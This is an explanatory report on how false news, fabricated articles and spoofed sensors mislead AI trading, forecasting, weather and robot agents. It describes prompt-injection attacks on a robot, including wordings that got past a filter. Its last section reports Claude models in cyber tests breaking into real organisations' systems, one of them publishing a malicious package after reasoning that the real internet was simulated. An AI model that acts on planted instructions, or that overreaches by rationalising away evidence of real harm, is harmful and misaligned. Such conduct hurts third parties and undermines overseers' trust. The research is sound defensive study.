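How often an attack succeeded depended heavily on what the agent already planned to do. Invented indicator readings succeeded 91 per cent of the time when the agent planned to hold, but 12 per cent when it planned to buy. Wang and Saxena attribute this to the real indicators, which already supported buying. The way success was measured may also explain part of the gap. The invented readings imitated signs of a rising price, so an agent that already planned to buy could believe them and still make the same purchase, which counted as a failed attack. Fact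 poisoning showed the reverse pattern, succeeding 69 per cent of the time when the agent planned to hold and 100 per cent when it planned to buy.

A false report of strong earnings changed 71 per cent of decisions, while a false report of weak earnings changed only 22 per cent. This is partly because the attack success rate counts only changed decisions, and an agent that owns no shares can believe bad news and go on doing nothing. The rate therefore does not show how many false stories the agent believed. Once the agent held a stock, the rate dropped to zero, but only because the agent was already planning to sell.

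The agent did check whether a story concerned the right company. Attacks that named a different company succeeded only 7 per cent of the time. Mixing the false story with up to 240 other headlines made no difference on the three stocks tested. But those headlines were general market news and none contradicted the false story, so the test doesn't show what happens when the agent also sees a genuine denial.

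A decision changed by false news does not always lose money. In a replay of two months of real prices, the agent's account started with $10,000 of its own money and could spend $20,000. Each false item led the agent to commit about $16,000. Repeated false good news left the account $1,309 better off on average than if nobody had interfered, because the market happened to rise and one stock rose a lot. Repeated false bad news cost it $309 on average. Even when the account profits, its owner has lost control of it and carries risks that somebody else chose.

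### How far the trading results reach

The main results come from one simple agent on an old, small model, and only side tests covered larger models. GPT-4o ignored the invented indicators and the claims of agreement between sources, but the two strongest false facts changed its decision 93 per cent of the time. GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, changed its decision in 45 per cent of runs across five attacks. It did not act on the false facts for two stocks in which it had no position, but they changed its decision in a third or more of runs for the other three, which it already held. Each of these tests used five stocks and three runs per attack, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

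In the main test, the false item came at the end of the news under a label that marked it as adversarial, which should make an attack harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision in that test, but it did in 46 per cent of runs when the same text appeared unlabelled at the top of the news. Three models from OpenAI and Google changed theirs in 60 to 72 per cent of the unlabelled runs. The researchers had picked the twelve texts that worked best on their main agent, so these figures are for strong attacks rather than typical ones.

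The control is also weak, because repeating the decision with nothing added rules out chance but not the possibility that any extra block of text would sometimes change the agent's decision. Wang and Saxena acknowledge this and point to a test of wording. When they kept the false arrest report but removed the words that made it sound official or urgent, the success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero. Adding text therefore isn't enough by itself, at least for that report. But the test used only one stock for each text and five runs per wording, which is weak evidence about trading agents in general.

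### Testing forecasts

False news can shift a forecasting system's output by degrees, because the system gives a probability rather than an order, as a trading agent does. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested systems that search the news and then estimate how likely an event is. It used 500 questions whose answers are now known, mostly from prediction markets, and an archive of 17.4 million news articles. Each system could retrieve only articles archived before the forecast date. The researchers did not rely on the dates printed on the articles, because some were years in the future.

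For each question, the system writes search queries, retrieves 20 articles, rates their relevance, summarises the best ones and takes the median of five forecasts. The three systems ran on small open models, two on versions of Qwen and one on Hermes, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). To simulate an attack, the researchers had a language model write false articles of 350 to 500 words, then added them to the collection on their own computers without publishing any.

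A forecast counts as flipped if it crosses 0.5 towards the answer the attacker wants. Only forecasts that start on the other side of 0.5 are eligible. When the attacker wanted "yes" from the basic Qwen system, one fabricated article flipped 56 per cent of eligible forecasts, five flipped 74 per cent and ten flipped 89 per cent. In the main test, the attacker always pushed against the system's original forecast, and five articles flipped 69 to 73 per cent in the two Qwen systems.

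Some forecasts would have flipped without any attack. To find out how many, Lu and Zhang ran the same system twice on genuine news with different random seeds, the numbers that set the model's random choices. In the basic Qwen system, 12 per cent of forecasts crossed 0.5 by chance, and the average forecast moved by 0.06. An effect no larger than this noise floor could not be distinguished from chance.

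The experiment also included a placebo, because adding any relevant article might move a forecast. The placebo was five articles per question that gave equal weight to both answers. In the basic Qwen system, it flipped 30 per cent of eligible forecasts upwards and 17 per cent downwards. Five slanted articles flipped 74 per cent towards "yes", so about 44 percentage points of that came from the slant. This net effect was between 41 and 54 points across all three systems. The 56 per cent that a single article flipped overstates the falsehood's effect, but it can't be corrected in the same way because the placebo always had five articles.

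The placebo may also have been less neutral than intended. Lu and Zhang's printed example, about the cryptocurrency company Tether, mentions subpoenas from two regulators and a past shortfall in reserves. If other placebo articles were similar, the subtraction removes too much and the real effect of the slant is larger than measured.

### Scoring the damage

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. If *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it did not, then

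Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. One question was whether Tether would become insolvent in 2025. It did not, so *y* = 0. With genuine news, the basic Qwen system gave a probability of 0.15 and scored 0.15² = 0.0225. With five false articles about missing reserves and regulators' findings, it gave 0.95 and scored 0.95² = 0.9025, about forty times as high. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, so if the articles had only moved the forecast to 0.5, the score would have been 0.25.

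The forgeries were not especially good. One of the Tether articles quotes an analyst called Jane Doe at "XYZ Investment Bank", placeholder names that would probably have made a human editor stop reading.

Averaged over all 500 questions, the attack worsened the more careful Qwen system's score from 0.184 to 0.372. But the systems were weak forecasters even without the attack. Only 15 per cent of the events happened, so answering 0.15 to every question would have scored 0.127, better than any of the systems did on genuine articles. The basic Qwen system scored 0.250, the same as answering 0.5 every time. False articles that pushed it towards "no" improved its score to 0.217, because "no" was usually correct. Lu and Zhang accept that larger models may be more sceptical.

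The more careful system's answers shifted further under attack than the basic one's, although it was instructed to consider how rarely such events happen and to distrust single-source reports. Its stricter relevance filter is a likely cause. False articles written to fit the question scored an average of 5.8 out of 6 for relevance and genuine ones 3.4, so the stricter filter mostly removed genuine articles. On average, 3.7 of the 5 articles left in the careful system were false, compared with 4.1 of 10 in the basic one.

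*The Facade of Truth* (2026) includes a single case, chosen as an illustration, in which fabricated evidence made GPT-5 more inclined to believe a false claim and then changed what it recommended. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) studies forecasting, and its main finding is that a single fake article changes the forecast.

### Does it matter who is said to have reported it?

The two main studies seem to disagree about whether the apparent source of false news affects how much it influences an AI system. Lu and Zhang put different publishers' names on the same false articles. The articles moved forecasts by an average of 0.215 when labelled with major news agencies, 0.214 with the outlets most common in the collection, and 0.212 with obscure websites. When Wang and Saxena removed the words "federal investigators" from a false report of an arrest, its success rate fell from 100 per cent to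 zero. They conclude that a trading agent weighs signs of a source that a forecasting system ignores.

A simpler explanation is that the studies changed different things. Lu and Zhang changed only the publisher's name, which is a label attached to the article. The phrase "federal investigators" is part of the claim itself and implies that officials have acted. Lu and Zhang also told the model that wrote the articles to include concrete figures and quotations from named officials, so the article attributed to an obscure website had as much official-sounding detail as the one attributed to a news agency. Their system then turned every article into bullet points before making a forecast, so the publisher's name may have had little chance to affect the result.

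On this reading, both results fit a model whose responses depend on how authoritative the text sounds and very little on where it came from. An attacker could easily exploit this, because anyone can write "federal investigators" into a sentence. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the studies differ in their models, tasks and number of trials, and neither tested both a publisher's label and a source named within the text on the same agent.

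Adding the cautious phrase "unconfirmed reports suggest" to Wang and Saxena's false stories lowered their success by 60 to 80 per cent. But an agent that ignored all confident, urgent reports with official sources would also miss most important real news. Both studies also tested defences, with mixed results.

### Newer models and old hoaxes

An earlier study, Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (September 2026), tested the more recent models GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI), DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google). Each model received 300 shares and a series of market situations, some with a headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company. With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77 per cent of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

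The headline named a regulator but gave no source, which again suggests that the wording of a claim matters more than its publisher. In the October study, a false report of an SEC investigation changed only 29 per cent of decisions. The newer models already owned the shares and could sell them, while the October agent usually owned none, so the difference does not necessarily mean that the newer models are easier to deceive.

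The researchers also replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2000 a fake press release about Emulex, an American technology company, wiped $2.2 billion off its value in 16 minutes. All three models sold everything in every trial when shown a version of that release. When shown the 2013 White House tweet with "the President" in place of Obama's name, DeepSeek sold in 99 per cent of decisions and Gemini in 96 per cent. Luna almost always held its shares after reading the tweet or a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and usually replied that the news needed confirmation.

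When the tweet included Obama's name, Gemini sold only 28 per cent of the time, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. It had apparently recognised the event from its training data. Changing that one name removed this protection, so a test built on famous hoaxes can make a model look better at spotting fabricated news than it is. Luna's caution looks more useful because it requested confirmation of the tweet even without the name, though it did not do so for the Emulex release.

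None of these studies tested the strongest models available in autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

### One feed and many agents

If fifty outdoor venues subscribe to the same weather feed and their agents run on the same model, one false gale warning could close all fifty. Trading agents may share even more. They read the same public news, and many run on a handful of models from a few companies, which learned from similar text what a credible report looks like. Human traders often disagree about a story, which helps to steady prices because sellers can find buyers. If agents all decide to sell after reading the same story, there are no buyers among them.

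A formula from statistics shows why numbers alone are little protection. Suppose *N* agents make errors of similar size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. Averaging the agents' judgements then reduces error only as much as averaging *n* independent ones would, where

*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

In their September study, Wang and Saxena cite an experiment in which ten forecasting models in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. This formula gives a correlation of about 0.68 for that result. At that correlation, a thousand agents would still be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

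Researchers have measured correlated errors among language models in experiments, but not in real markets. The September study also cites a market simulation by Ross and colleagues, in which agents that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and more capable models behaved more alike.

To test how such agreement could affect prices, Wang and Saxena simulated a market for one thinly traded stock. Each agent held 300 shares, made a decision every four minutes and acted as often as the real models had in the earlier trials. The researchers defined a flash crash as a fall of 5 per cent or more. After the false SEC headline, the market crashed in 2 per cent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92 per cent with 200 and every run with 300. The price recovered within minutes, but with 400 agents the investors lost 5.2 per cent of their holdings because the agents had sold near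 the bottom.

The result depends on how close together in time the agents act. When each agent ran on its own schedule, at intervals of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 per cent of runs, though 600 still did so in 97 per cent. In a market that could absorb five times as much selling, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1 per cent of the agent accounts Robinhood reports, but they would all have to hold the same stock and make decisions as if they were one model. Nobody outside the brokers knows how closely real accounts match those conditions.

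Agreement among agents can also help. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random in a simulated market, which kept prices closer to the asset's true value. The paper infers that correlated behaviour need not destabilise a market. Prices improved because the agents correctly judged how far the price was from the true value, and false news interferes with that judgement. The same uniformity could therefore steady prices on an ordinary day and make a successful hoax worse.

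The danger from language-model agents in real markets is still theoretical. Wang and Saxena say in the October study that they did not measure herding, the tendency of traders to move together. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of such systems, calls simultaneous selling and flash crashes "mechanistically plausible". *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a loop that could sustain a false signal, in which trading moves the price, the press reports the move, and agents read the report as fresh evidence. The closest thing to an observed case is the market fall of April 2013, which involved programs far simpler than today's agents.

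None of these studies documents a real loss that an agent caused by acting on planted news. They used past prices, private copies of the news and simulated markets. Such a loss would be hard to recognise from outside, because a broker who sees an agent's sell order may not see the article that prompted it.

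## Weather stations, cameras and other physical sensors

False evidence can reach an agent through sensors as well as news stories. Someone can make an instrument report something untrue, or alter its readings on the way to the agent. Both are forms of sensor spoofing, and the path of a single temperature reading shows where they can happen.

Many weather stations measure temperature with a fine platinum wire, whose electrical resistance rises as it warms. In a common type, the resistance in ohms at a temperature of *T* degrees Celsius is roughly

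*R* = 100 × (1 + 0.0039*T*)

At 22°C, the sensor's resistance is about 108.6 ohms. A circuit in the station measures the resistance, software converts it into a temperature, and the station sends out the temperature with its station code and the time. A data company may then keep only the highest value of the day. The deployer's software then writes something like "Today's high at the airport: 22°C" into the agent's context. The agent can't tell from this sentence whether the air stayed that warm all afternoon or for five minutes.

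Reporting 22°C on a 17°C evening requires an error equivalent to about two ohms of resistance in the thermometer's wire. Someone could warm the air next to the wire, in which case the instrument works perfectly but measures air that no longer resembles the air around the airport. They could also replace the wire or change its calibration, the stored figures that convert resistance into temperature. Wear and careless repairs can have the same effect unintentionally. Or they could leave the station alone and change the number in the channel or software that handles its readings.

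Each method needs different access. Warming the air requires someone to stand near the station, and altering the device usually means opening it. Someone can change the number from another country, but only with access to a computer system. The defences differ too. A digital signature lets a recipient check which device sent a reading and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether someone heated the thermometer before it took the reading.

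The crowd counter at the venue's gates has the same three weak points. A group of teenagers could walk in and out until the agent treats the venue as full, a technician could install the counter badly, or an intruder on the venue's network could send false counts that appear to come from the counter.

### The Paris temperature spikes

In April 2026, the surroundings of a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport, near Paris, became a police matter. The thermometer is part of a weather station that belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, used the station's readings to settle daily bets on the highest temperature in Paris.

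The station recorded sudden evening jumps of 4°C on 6 April and 5°C on 15 April, and each produced the highest temperature of its day. According to *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, the temperature on 15 April had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when it climbed from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped abruptly at around the same time. Warming air by five degrees without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by roughly a quarter, so the drop is consistent with a heat source close to the station, but it doesn't identify one.

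Traders made money from both spikes. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports winnings of $14,000 on 6 April, while other accounts give $16,500. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), one trader bet $119 on 15 April that the temperature would pass about 18°C and made a profit of $21,398. The odds were about 180 to 1, so other traders thought this outcome had well under a 1 per cent chance. The bet was 20 times the trader's typical stake, and the trader later deleted the account.

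Members of Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, noticed both spikes and reported them to Météo-France. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the jump. Météo-France technicians examined the data and inspected the station. Météo-France then filed a complaint with the airport police, alleging tampering with an automated data processing system. On 19 April, Polymarket began settling its Paris bets with readings from another airport, Le Bourget.

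The complaint is an allegation, and nobody has publicly established what happened. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who also reported the readings, told Bloomberg that there had been "a data manipulation", but that was his own judgement. The popular story that someone used a battery-powered hair dryer began as speculation on internet forums. Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) quotes another meteorologist, Paul Marquis, who considers a heating device of that kind the most plausible explanation. Clubic also relays that Le Monde's reporters saw a one-metre fence beside a public road at the site, with no camera covering it. Someone could easily have reached the thermometer, but this isn't evidence that anyone did.

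The latest official account is *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), dated 17 July, from France's gambling regulator, the ANJ. It states that the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and that weather sensors "may have been hacked". No arrest, charge or finding appears to have become public since. The word "hacked" suggests a computer intrusion, but the leading theory involves only heat.

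The day before, the regulator had ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket on the ground that the site promotes illegal gambling. The order therefore doesn't establish what happened to the thermometer. Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026) reported that Polymarket was contesting the ban in August. In a statement about the order, Polymarket said it was in dialogue with the cybercrime unit.

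### When a reading is worth money

Polymarket settled the Paris bets with a fixed rule, not an AI agent. The rule paid whoever had bet on the highest reading from a named station. An agent given only that reading and the same instructions would have paid them too. It could have done better if its deployer had given it, in advance, access to data from nearby stations and permission to delay payment. The weather enthusiasts noticed the problem by looking at that kind of data.

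For as long as only pilots and forecasters relied on the thermometer, hardly anyone had a reason to interfere with it. Bets changed that. If an attempt to falsify a reading has a probability *p* of working, brings winnings of *G* when it does, and costs *c* in stakes, effort and the risk of punishment, it pays on average when

*pG* > *c*

If the winnings matched those of 15 April, even a one-in-ten chance of success would be worth over $2,000 before costs. A low fence may have been adequate while *G* was close to zero. But the station can become a target without changing at all, because people who have never seen it can raise *G* by writing contracts that depend on it.

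Parametric insurance can also reward false readings, because it pays out when a measurement passes an agreed level, without proof of a loss. Hallali was watching the airport's readings because his firm certifies this kind of insurance. A deployer can accidentally create the same incentive to falsify readings. If the venue's agent refunds every ticket when the wind gauge shows gusts above a certain speed, anyone who regrets buying a ticket would gain from a false gust reading.

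The sums bet on the weather are growing. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that climate and weather bets on Kalshi, a competitor of Polymarket, are on course for $1.1 billion a year, and that Kalshi will use data from The Weather Company to verify some outcomes. The article's headline describes these markets as nearly impossible to insider trade, since nobody has private knowledge of tomorrow's weather. But a market that is safe from insider trading can still be vulnerable to somebody producing the result, which is the suspicion in Paris.

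Changing the station may not help much either. Market analyst Aakash Gupta, cited by Clubic, argues that Polymarket replaced one exposed data point with another that is no more secure. A bet that depended on several stations would be harder to rig, because someone would have to heat all of them at once.

People with no stake in the bets bear part of the risk. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the airport's weather readings for take-offs and landings, to choose runways and to space aircraft. Hallali warned that a mistake in these data can be dangerous. A few minutes of falsely high temperature readings in April seem to have harmed nobody, but a person who heats a thermometer to win a bet cannot know who else is relying on it.

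### Small changes to a weather model's data

If someone did falsify the Paris readings, the change was conspicuous, because the temperature jumped five degrees at one station but not at its neighbours. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) tested whether changes too small for anyone to notice could make an AI forecasting model predict a false storm or miss a real one.

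Their target was GenCast, a Google model that learned to forecast from past weather data instead of simulating atmospheric physics. It works on a grid of points covering the Earth, each with values for temperature, wind, pressure and other quantities. Instruments are rarely exactly at these points, so forecasting centres first estimate the values by combining nearby observations with an earlier short-range forecast, allowing for the likely error in each. This step is called data assimilation. Satellites supply about 90 per cent of the observations.

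GenCast predicts the next state of the grid from the two most recent ones, starting with random noise and refining it over many steps. It then uses each prediction as input for the next to forecast further ahead. Repeating the whole process with different noise produces a range of possible forecasts.

The attack adds small changes, written δ, to the two starting states and searches for the ones that bring a later forecast closest to what the attacker wants. In simplified form, the search is to

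minimise *A*( *f*(*X*₁ + δ₁, *X*₂ + δ₂) )

where *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the two starting states, *f* is the forecasting model, and *A* measures how far the forecast is from the attacker's target, such as a gale over London. Two limits keep the changes inconspicuous. For each quantity they must average zero, so the attacker can't simply make the whole planet warmer, and their typical size must stay below the ordinary variation in the measurements. Weather data always contain errors, and the attack hides among them.

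To find good values for δ, the attacker has to work out how each input affects the forecast. Doing this exactly through all of GenCast's refinement steps would take too much computing power. Imgrund and colleagues found an approximation that uses fewer steps, and report that their attack using it succeeds more often than any earlier attack.

Changing less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements was enough to create false forecasts of heavy rain, high winds and extreme heat at chosen places. A single polar-orbiting weather satellite supplies more than that. The attack could also hide real events, which is more dangerous because people who receive no warning may stay in a storm's path. In a replay of Hurricane Katrina, which devastated New Orleans in 2005, the altered data made the storm appear to miss the city. Even under theoretically ideal conditions, the researchers detected the altered data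 less than 3.1 per cent of the time.

The attacker needs complete knowledge of the forecasting model, which is realistic because developers have published most of the leading models. The attacker must also be able to alter observations, for instance by sabotaging a satellite operator from within, breaking into a ground station or interfering with a transmission. A government could alter data from its own satellites, and different countries operate nearly a hundred polar-orbiting satellites.

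The researchers changed values on the finished grid, after data assimilation. Someone who controlled a satellite would have to change observations before that step and predict how the forecasting centre would blend them with other data. The study is therefore strong evidence that GenCast is sensitive to tiny, well-chosen errors, but weaker evidence that the operator of one satellite could fake a hurricane.

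Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying the large-scale use of AI weather models unless forecasters can fully trust the sources of their data. Forecasters may never have that trust, because rival governments control so many of the satellites. Delay also has a drawback, since the researchers report that GenCast predicts extreme weather better than the best traditional system, and better warnings save lives. Whether to wait depends on how likely an attack is compared with how many ordinary storms the older systems forecast badly, and they don't make that comparison.

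An agent that reads the finished forecast is in no position to help, because the error lies several organisations upstream.

### A robot that obeys labels, speech and range readings

Agents that control machines often read their own sensors directly. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested a small wheeled robot in simulation. The robot runs on ROS 2, widely used open-source software that lets a robot's programs exchange messages over named channels. A language model reads the sensor data and picks an action, which ordinary software converts into wheel speeds. Dorzhiev falsified text captured by a camera, speech picked up by a microphone, and distances measured by a laser.

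The camera channel depends on software that recognises printed text. The robot reads a label on an object and follows its instruction, such as driving to zone A. In the attacks, the label named zone A but then added an order to go to zone B instead, and an attack succeeded if the robot drove to zone B. Dorzhiev ran three wordings of the attack 100 times each on five models.

Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B never followed the plainest wording, which told them to ignore the earlier instruction, but they always followed the added order when it imitated the formatting that developers use for instructions. Llama 3.3 70B and the smallest model, Gemma 3n, followed all three wordings in every run. DeepSeek V4 Flash followed one of the formatted versions in 61 per cent of runs. Larger models were therefore no safer than smaller ones in this test, although Dorzhiev cautions that it included only one model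 of each size and that the models also differed in their training.

These rates are far above the few per cent that Khodayari and colleagues measured for commands on web pages. Much of the difference probably arises because this robot gets its instructions from labels, so it has to choose between two instructions from the same source. A model summarising a web page doesn't need to follow any instructions on the page. The figures are therefore weak evidence about robots that read labels only for information.

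In the speech test, a synthetic voice spoke the commands and OpenAI's Whisper software transcribed them. The transcripts contained errors but kept the meaning of the malicious commands. Someone attacking a real robot this way would need to be within earshot but would not need access to its computers. However, the study used one recording of each wording, transcribed it once and gave the same text to the model 30 times. Software also generated the images of the labels, some of which were blurred. Neither test shows how well the attacks would work in poor light or a noisy warehouse.

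Dorzhiev also built a filter for the text from these two channels. It uses a list of rules to find suspicious phrases and sends doubtful cases to a second language model to judge. The filter stopped every attack whose wording it was designed for and let all 20 harmless commands through. Reworded attacks got past it in 58 of 570 trials, or 10.2 per cent. All 58 failures came from 2 of the 19 wordings. One got through in all 30 of its trials and the other in 28 of 30, so an attacker who found either could rely on it. The rules had classed both as clean, so the second model never examined them.

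The robot's laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object in 360 directions. Software groups these directions into eight sectors and describes each sector as clear or close, based on the shortest distance in it. This description goes into the system prompt, the part of the context that normally holds the deployer's instructions, so the filter never checks it. The attack program sent false measurements in place of the real ones ten times a second, and these contained no command.

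| False readings | What the model was told | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 metres ahead, 3.5 metres elsewhere | Front close, everything else clear | Turned left |
| 0.3 metres in every direction | Everything close | Stopped |
| 3.5 metres ahead, 0.3 metres elsewhere | Front clear, everything else close | Stopped |

Dorzhiev tested this channel on one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 30 runs for each pattern, and all 90 runs succeeded. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the model ran at a setting that removes nearly all randomness, so 30 runs with the same description are not much more informative than one. The first two reactions are also correct for the readings the model received, since a robot with an object 30 centimetres in front of it should turn. In the third pattern, the way ahead was open, but the robot stopped because a rule for being boxed in took precedence.

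Dorzhiev attributes the perfect score to a missing check. The model didn't compare the laser's readings with another sensor's or with the laser's own readings from a moment earlier, although obstacles don't normally appear on every side at once. None of the three patterns hid a real obstacle, so the study didn't test telling the robot that its path is clear when a person is standing in it, which would be more dangerous than making it stop for nothing.

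The range attack also requires much more access than an attack using a printed label or a spoken sentence. The attacker must be able to send messages on the robot's internal network, for example through a compromised program on the robot or on a connected machine. By default, ROS 2 doesn't check who sent a message. Dorzhiev acknowledges that someone with this access could skip the sensors and send commands straight to the wheels. False readings are harder to catch, though, because the robot's own controller issues the resulting commands and the logs look plausible.

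Authentication, which makes each program prove its identity before others accept its messages, would prevent the range attack. DDS Security, an existing standard from an industry body called the Object Management Group, provides this for the messaging system that ROS 2 normally uses. Each program receives a digital certificate and a signed list of the channels it may write to, so a program without permission to publish laser readings can't replace the real ones. ROS 2 supports the standard but leaves it off by default, and someone has to issue the certificates and keep them current. An attacker who takes over the program that legitimately publishes the readings could still falsify them.

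### When a genuine sensor is wrong

Authentication can't detect a false reading from a genuine device. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much damage one faulty sensor can do, even without an attacker or a language model. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air appeared too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

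On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 final report that the active angle-of-attack sensor had been reading about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. Acting on those readings, the plane's automated flight-control software, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, after MCAS again acted on false readings from one sensor. Boeing then changed the software to compare both sensors and stay inactive when they disagree.

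A language model in place of MCAS might have detected that the pilots kept pulling the other way, or it might have produced a reason to disregard this. Either way, it could have used the second sensor only if an engineer had given it that sensor's reading. Voting among several sensors extends the idea of using a second one.

Standards for physical sites also mostly address honest errors. The World Meteorological Organization rates land stations from 1 to 5 by how well their surroundings suit the measurement, including whether heat sources such as buildings and paved ground are nearby. A station can get a good rating even if anyone could reach it by climbing a low fence. At Charles de Gaulle, somebody has put a small padlock on the door of the thermometer's shelter since the suspicions arose. The padlock makes the instrument harder to touch, but the shelter has to let in outside air for the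 thermometer to work, and that air can include warm air from a nearby device.

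## Simulated inputs and agents that misjudge whether the world is real

Simulated sensors let a deployer rehearse rare or dangerous events without harm. The venue's owner can't wait for a real gale to find out whether the agent would close the gates, and can't overcrowd the ground to see whether the agent notices. In the trials before the season, the software standing in for the crowd counter could report 9,000 people in a space for 6,000, then stop sending data, then report -40. The owner could also replay the same emergency after every change to the agent's instructions.

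Whether a rehearsal is safe depends on what the agent's actions are connected to, as well as on where its inputs come from.

| | Simulated actions | Real actions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated inputs | Rehearsal: an invented gale closes gates that exist only in software | Mix-up: an invented gale closes the real gates and refunds real tickets |
| Real inputs | Shadow running: the agent reads the live feeds, and software only logs what it would have done | Normal operation: a real gale warning closes the real gates |

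A rehearsal can't hurt anyone, but it only tests the agent against events that somebody thought to simulate. Shadow running exposes the agent to real feeds, including their gaps and errors, but the world does not react to the agent. If the agent "closes" the gates at five o'clock, the real counter keeps counting people in, and the agent may conclude that the gates are broken. Shadow running therefore suits single decisions better than long sequences. In normal operation, the agent's mistakes have real effects, even when false news or faulty sensors cause them.

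People can also mistake a drill for a real event. On 13 January 2018, staff at Hawaii's emergency agency held an unannounced missile drill. The recorded message began and ended with the word "exercise" but also included the sentence "This is not a drill." One officer, who later said he had believed the attack was real, sent a warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

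At the venue, software could prevent this by marking every simulated reading at its source and never moving the real gates in response to a marked reading. The mark should be separate from the text the agent reads, because if the agent relied on the words "this is only a drill", anyone could make it ignore a real emergency by emailing it those words.

The table shows how inputs and actions are connected, but an agent can be wrong about which cell describes its situation. An agent that believes it is in a rehearsal may take actions in normal operation that it would otherwise refuse.

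### The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 of its test runs after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs.

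Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional network. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Anthropic had also set no limits on where the models could look.

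Each of the three models judged its surroundings differently. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. It wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections. It also took the year given by the machines, 2026, as a sign of staging. A model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so a later date can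 look false to it even when it is correct. When 15 real systems installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

The third model, an internal research model, also spent most of its run treating the machines it reached as simulated. It then noticed that a machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

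In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. The models had done what the exercise asked, but they held a false belief that Anthropic called arguably reasonable. Test environments often include realistic details, so a realistic target does not prove that a model has left the simulation.

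Anthropic still criticised the models' conduct. Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish its package, and even tried to obtain money for a phone number it needed to open an email account. Anthropic said this fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed. It also thought the research model should have stopped sooner. That model was the newest of the three and the only one to stop, but Anthropic warned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

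### Why Anthropic changed its reading

The July account relied heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. A model that writes "this is a simulation" may be giving its reason for acting or making an excuse. On 9 September, Anthropic accepted in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it should not have made such strong claims based on such statements. It also added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs.

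Anthropic now sees two faults in the models' conduct, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. A model shows biased reasoning when it interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness when it keeps trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm. Much of the evidence comes from replays, in which researchers restart a run from a chosen point, often after changing what the model sees, and record what it does next.

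Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence when it was not already following a plan. Researchers showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79 per cent of them probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified such evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the researchers asked the copies directly whether the results were real and nobody had asked the original. But that difference explains less well why the original described 72 per cent of the results as part of the simulation.

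The agent's answers also changed during the run. The researchers paused the run at many points and asked the agent whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it said they might in about 88 per cent of its answers. By the time it published, more than 1,300 actions later, it almost never said so.

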